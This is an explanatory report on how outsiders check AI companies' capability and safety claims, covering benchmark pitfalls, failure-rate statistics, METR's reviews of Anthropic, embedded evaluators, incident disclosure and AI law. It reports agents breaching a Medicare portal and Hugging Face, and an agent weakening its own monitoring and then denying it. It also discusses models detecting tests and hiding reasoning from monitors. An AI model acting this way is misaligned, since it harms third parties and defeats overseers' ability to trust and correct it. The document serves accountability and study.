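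Scoring rules can have a similar effect. After the release of Llama 4, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that it had been rejecting some multiple-choice answers because of their wording, and began to accept replies such as "The best answer is A". Meta's Scout model then rose from 36 to 43 points on Artificial Analysis's index, while its Maverick model gained one point, The Decoder reported. The old rule had distorted the comparison between the two models as well as their scores.

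Limits on computing matter for the same reason. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens in one set of cybersecurity tests but up to 100 million on its earlier range. A model that runs out of tokens during a task is marked as failing, even if it could have finished with more.

Forecasts based on such tests can also be too low. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, by February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend.

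Forecasters can overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model's time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the new Claude Opus 4.6. The plausible range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate was weak evidence for such a large revision. METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours, which suggests that her original forecast may have been fairly good, although the figure came from a different set of tasks.

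A low score is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than an honestly obtained high score, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better harness or more time. Testers should try several harnesses and time limits before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

A tester who tries 27 harnesses and publishes only the best score repeats the problem with Meta's 27 variants. The usual solution is to choose the harness using one set of tasks and measure the score on another. Sol's higher ARC score came from puzzles that were already public, so repeating the test on hidden puzzles would show how much of the gain carries over.

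## Outside checks of AI companies' safety claims

Safety claims are harder to check than capability claims. The UK's AI Security Institute needed only a few successful runs to prove that two OpenAI models could compromise a hardened test network. A company's claim that its model will not attack real networks must also hold in situations that nobody has tried. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices to examine such claims. The evaluators can see more than most outsiders ever have, but the companies still control much of what the public may read.

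### One failure against many successes

Outside testers can quickly disprove a claim that a safeguard always works, because a single failure is enough. They can support such a claim only slowly, because no number of tests without a failure proves that harm cannot occur.

Outside checks have disproved some of AI companies' safety claims. METR's *Updates* summarises a three-week test from October 2026 in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee, both from AI safety organisations, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. That month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Checking whether this wider monitoring works will require a new test.

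### The rule of three

Statisticians can put a number on what a clean record is worth. Suppose testers try a safeguard n times and it never fails. If p is the true chance of failure in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, they set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

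p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a test finds no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, testers would see no failures less than 5% of the time. The last column of the table applies the bound to a hypothetical service that people use 10 million times a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures this would allow |
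|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. A single failure in n tests raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, which they hardly ever are. Suppose the tests represent a share c of the situations in which people will use the model, and nobody knows anything about the rest. The bound then becomes

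failure rate ≤ c · 3/n + (1 − c)

If a system passes 10,000 tests that represent 99% of real use, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.03%. Almost all of that comes from the untested 1%, so another million tests of the same kind would barely reduce it.

Dependence between trials causes a similar problem. A thousand small variations on ten questions may be little more informative than ten tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate after ten clean tests is 26%. If the graders notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Attackers increase the risk further because they look for weak spots and can try repeatedly. If a safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each independent attempt, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once.

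Anthropic's own records show that failures can occur very unevenly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet. One of them had attacked a real company's website in four runs. All four cases came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, in which the test environment accidentally misled the models. The average rate of such incidents across all the transcripts is extremely low, but it doesn't indicate the risk in that partner's evaluations.

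Unlike an aircraft part, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Running more trials does not solve this, because the model can recognise each one as a test and pass it. Testers can try to make a test look like ordinary work, but they need evidence that the model could not tell the difference.

### METR's review of a sabotage report

Tests alone cannot settle a safety claim, so companies also make arguments about what a model is able and inclined to do. In 2025 Anthropic wrote such an argument about the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and asked the non-profit evaluator METR to criticise it. Anthropic defined sabotage as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

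Anthropic's case rested on three main claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning when it attempted them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The first two claims depend on the model lacking an ability, so they become harder to defend as models improve.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It accepted the first of Anthropic's three claims and mostly accepted the other two. METR objected that a model might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing the goal down, so people who read its reasoning would find nothing suspicious. It also thought Anthropic had been too confident in ruling out that the model recognised its tests. METR still considered sabotage unlikely, partly because Opus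 4's abilities were so limited.

The most useful result came from METR's questions to Anthropic, which exposed a mistake that a reviewer with only the finished report could not have discovered. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Monitors can check this reasoning for bad intentions, but a model penalized in training for writing suspicious thoughts may learn to leave them out. METR asked whether training had put such pressure on the chain of thought, and Anthropic first replied that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

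METR's earlier draft listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists three significant and nine minor ones, mainly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems by then. Readers of the final documents therefore see a stronger argument than the one Anthropic first submitted.

METR discloses limits to its review. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's written answers, to check whether their accounts agreed, but it managed only one interview before publishing. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review the text before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing.

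METR was harsher in a later review. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's conclusion was probably true, but it went further than the evidence in its report supported. METR would probably have disagreed with it on that evidence alone, and agreed only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

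### What the evaluators may see and publish

For years, outside teams mostly tested models shortly before release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside teams in testing early versions of its models with their own methods. Such tests reveal little about how a company trains its models or uses them internally. But in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

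That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same on 12 September. Anthropic started with METR on 15 October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

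| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, with no announced end date | Six Apollo staff for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| What they see | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk team does | An agreed scope for each; for Transluce, a handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Who pays | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free computing | The same for METR; Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing |
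| Redaction and delay | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Veto | None over METR's reports | None over the assessors' reports as a whole, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Openness about limits | METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether they affected its findings | Apollo and Transluce may describe their conditions and limits |

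METR has nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the METR team received company equipment and a workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

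NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pilot is much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the pilot, but notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's promise.

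The ban on publishing about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement, because the public knows least about those models and they may be more capable than the released ones. Transluce will study at least one of them, and its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on a warning, but the published findings will cover only released models.

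Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another of the pilots, which is meant to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control during training, evaluations or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a definite answer. Apollo's right to describe the conditions of its work has already proved useful, because without it readers might have found an inconclusive report mildly reassuring.

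### How independent the evaluators are

METR depends much less on money from the companies it checks than ordinary auditors do, since auditors' clients usually pay them. It is funded mainly by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It refuses money from AI companies and from donors who work at the leading ones. It is also more independent than the Human Brain Project's advisers, who reported to people with a share of the budget.

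Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. METR uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies it assesses, and it could not do its most valuable work if they withdrew access. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the equity criterion, but it is debatable whether any evaluator that needs a company's permission to see anything is operationally independent.

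The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

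Gyges is right about embedded evaluators' authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have government backing, and a bank cannot dismiss them. Gyges's doubts about the evaluators' independence are harder to reconcile with METR's published work, because an evaluator anxious to please would be unlikely to have called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Still, METR ultimately agreed with the company's conclusion in both the 2025 and May 2026 reviews. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR declared a profitable model too dangerous to use.

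### What companies disclose about themselves

Evaluators see only part of what happens inside a company, so outsiders also rely on companies to report their own failures. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Companies have little reason to invent embarrassing incidents, so such reports are credible evidence that the incidents they describe happened, but much weaker evidence that no others did.

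Outsiders may not learn of an incident for months. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The magazine Information Age reported that the government did not learn of it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the people responsible for the portal could not examine the breach or warn anyone about it. An assurance in July that OpenAI's agents had caused no trouble for governments would have been false, and no outsider could have corrected it.

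The number of published incidents is also a poor way to compare companies. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than a company that waits for complaints, so it will look worse. Similarly, a report of "no concerning incidents" means little unless readers know how thoroughly the company searched. METR made a related point in 2025, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents.

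Outsiders can sometimes investigate an incident after the company has admitted it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved, for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They stated that, apart from the exceptions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Six days is very little time to understand an attack that lasted several days, but the report at least gave readers an account from people who do not work for OpenAI.

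A company can also scale back a claim before anything goes wrong. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network, and in 2025 Amodei set a goal for their methods to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was moving away from complete explanations, which had proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team saw more promise in tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already used monitors based on these tools, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

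If Anthropic later argues that a model is safe mainly because its internal activity looks harmless, critics can cite that statement by the company's own researchers.

### The case for secrecy and the replies

Companies have sensible reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic argues that attackers could misuse some of the information behind its safety work, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic redacted METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, telling METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For anyone who thinks the race between developers is dangerous, this is a safety reason as well as a commercial one.

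Sharing secrets with an evaluator carries risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key it used to run public models in March 2026 and spent a substantial amount of credit, and that others probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. It called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

Critics reply that when a reviewer publishes a verdict without the evidence, the public has to trust one more organisation. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic stated publicly that AI's speed-up of its research was significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested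 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched the central estimate but sounded more certain than the private version, and only someone with access to both could notice the difference.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass such tests. She argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if experts must rely on private judgement. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

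How much a redaction matters depends on what it removes. In 2025 METR examined Anthropic's redactions one by one and found them small and reasonable. Only a few concerned anything that affected its assessment. Anthropic's redactions to the November 2026 study of its research speed went much further, but METR was able to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. A second evaluator could read the same private material and reach its own verdict without seeing METR's, which would come close to a replication without revealing anything to competitors.

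### Legal duties

The checks described so far are voluntary, so a company can stop doing them, but laws on safety statements are harder to escape. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not misstate whether they follow it.

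SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An overclaim can easily meet both conditions, so the law will mostly catch companies that knew their claims were inflated or had no reasonable grounds for them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the law's revenue threshold.

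SB 53 also lets a company redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, much as METR compared Anthropic's.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A breach with minor direct effects, like the one in Australia, would probably not qualify. ABC News reported that in October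 OpenAI described a case closer to the definition, in which an agent had weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, and whether the case qualified would depend largely on whether that was right.

The European Union's AI Act relies less on voluntary disclosure. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally include the most powerful ones, to test their models, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Unlike METR at Anthropic, those experts would not need the company's consent.

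Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or giving it misleading information. These powers are considerable, but their effect depends on whether the Commission can find enough people who know how to test a frontier model. Many of those people work for the developers or for the few evaluators that already have access to the companies.

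The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use a much older law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if nobody meant to mislead them. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. That rule comes closer than SB 53 to prohibiting overclaims themselves, but it covers what companies tell consumers, not everything they say about catastrophic risk.

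In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law, but it can oblige a company to hand over internal documents it would never have shown an evaluator. Executives who lie under oath also risk prosecution.
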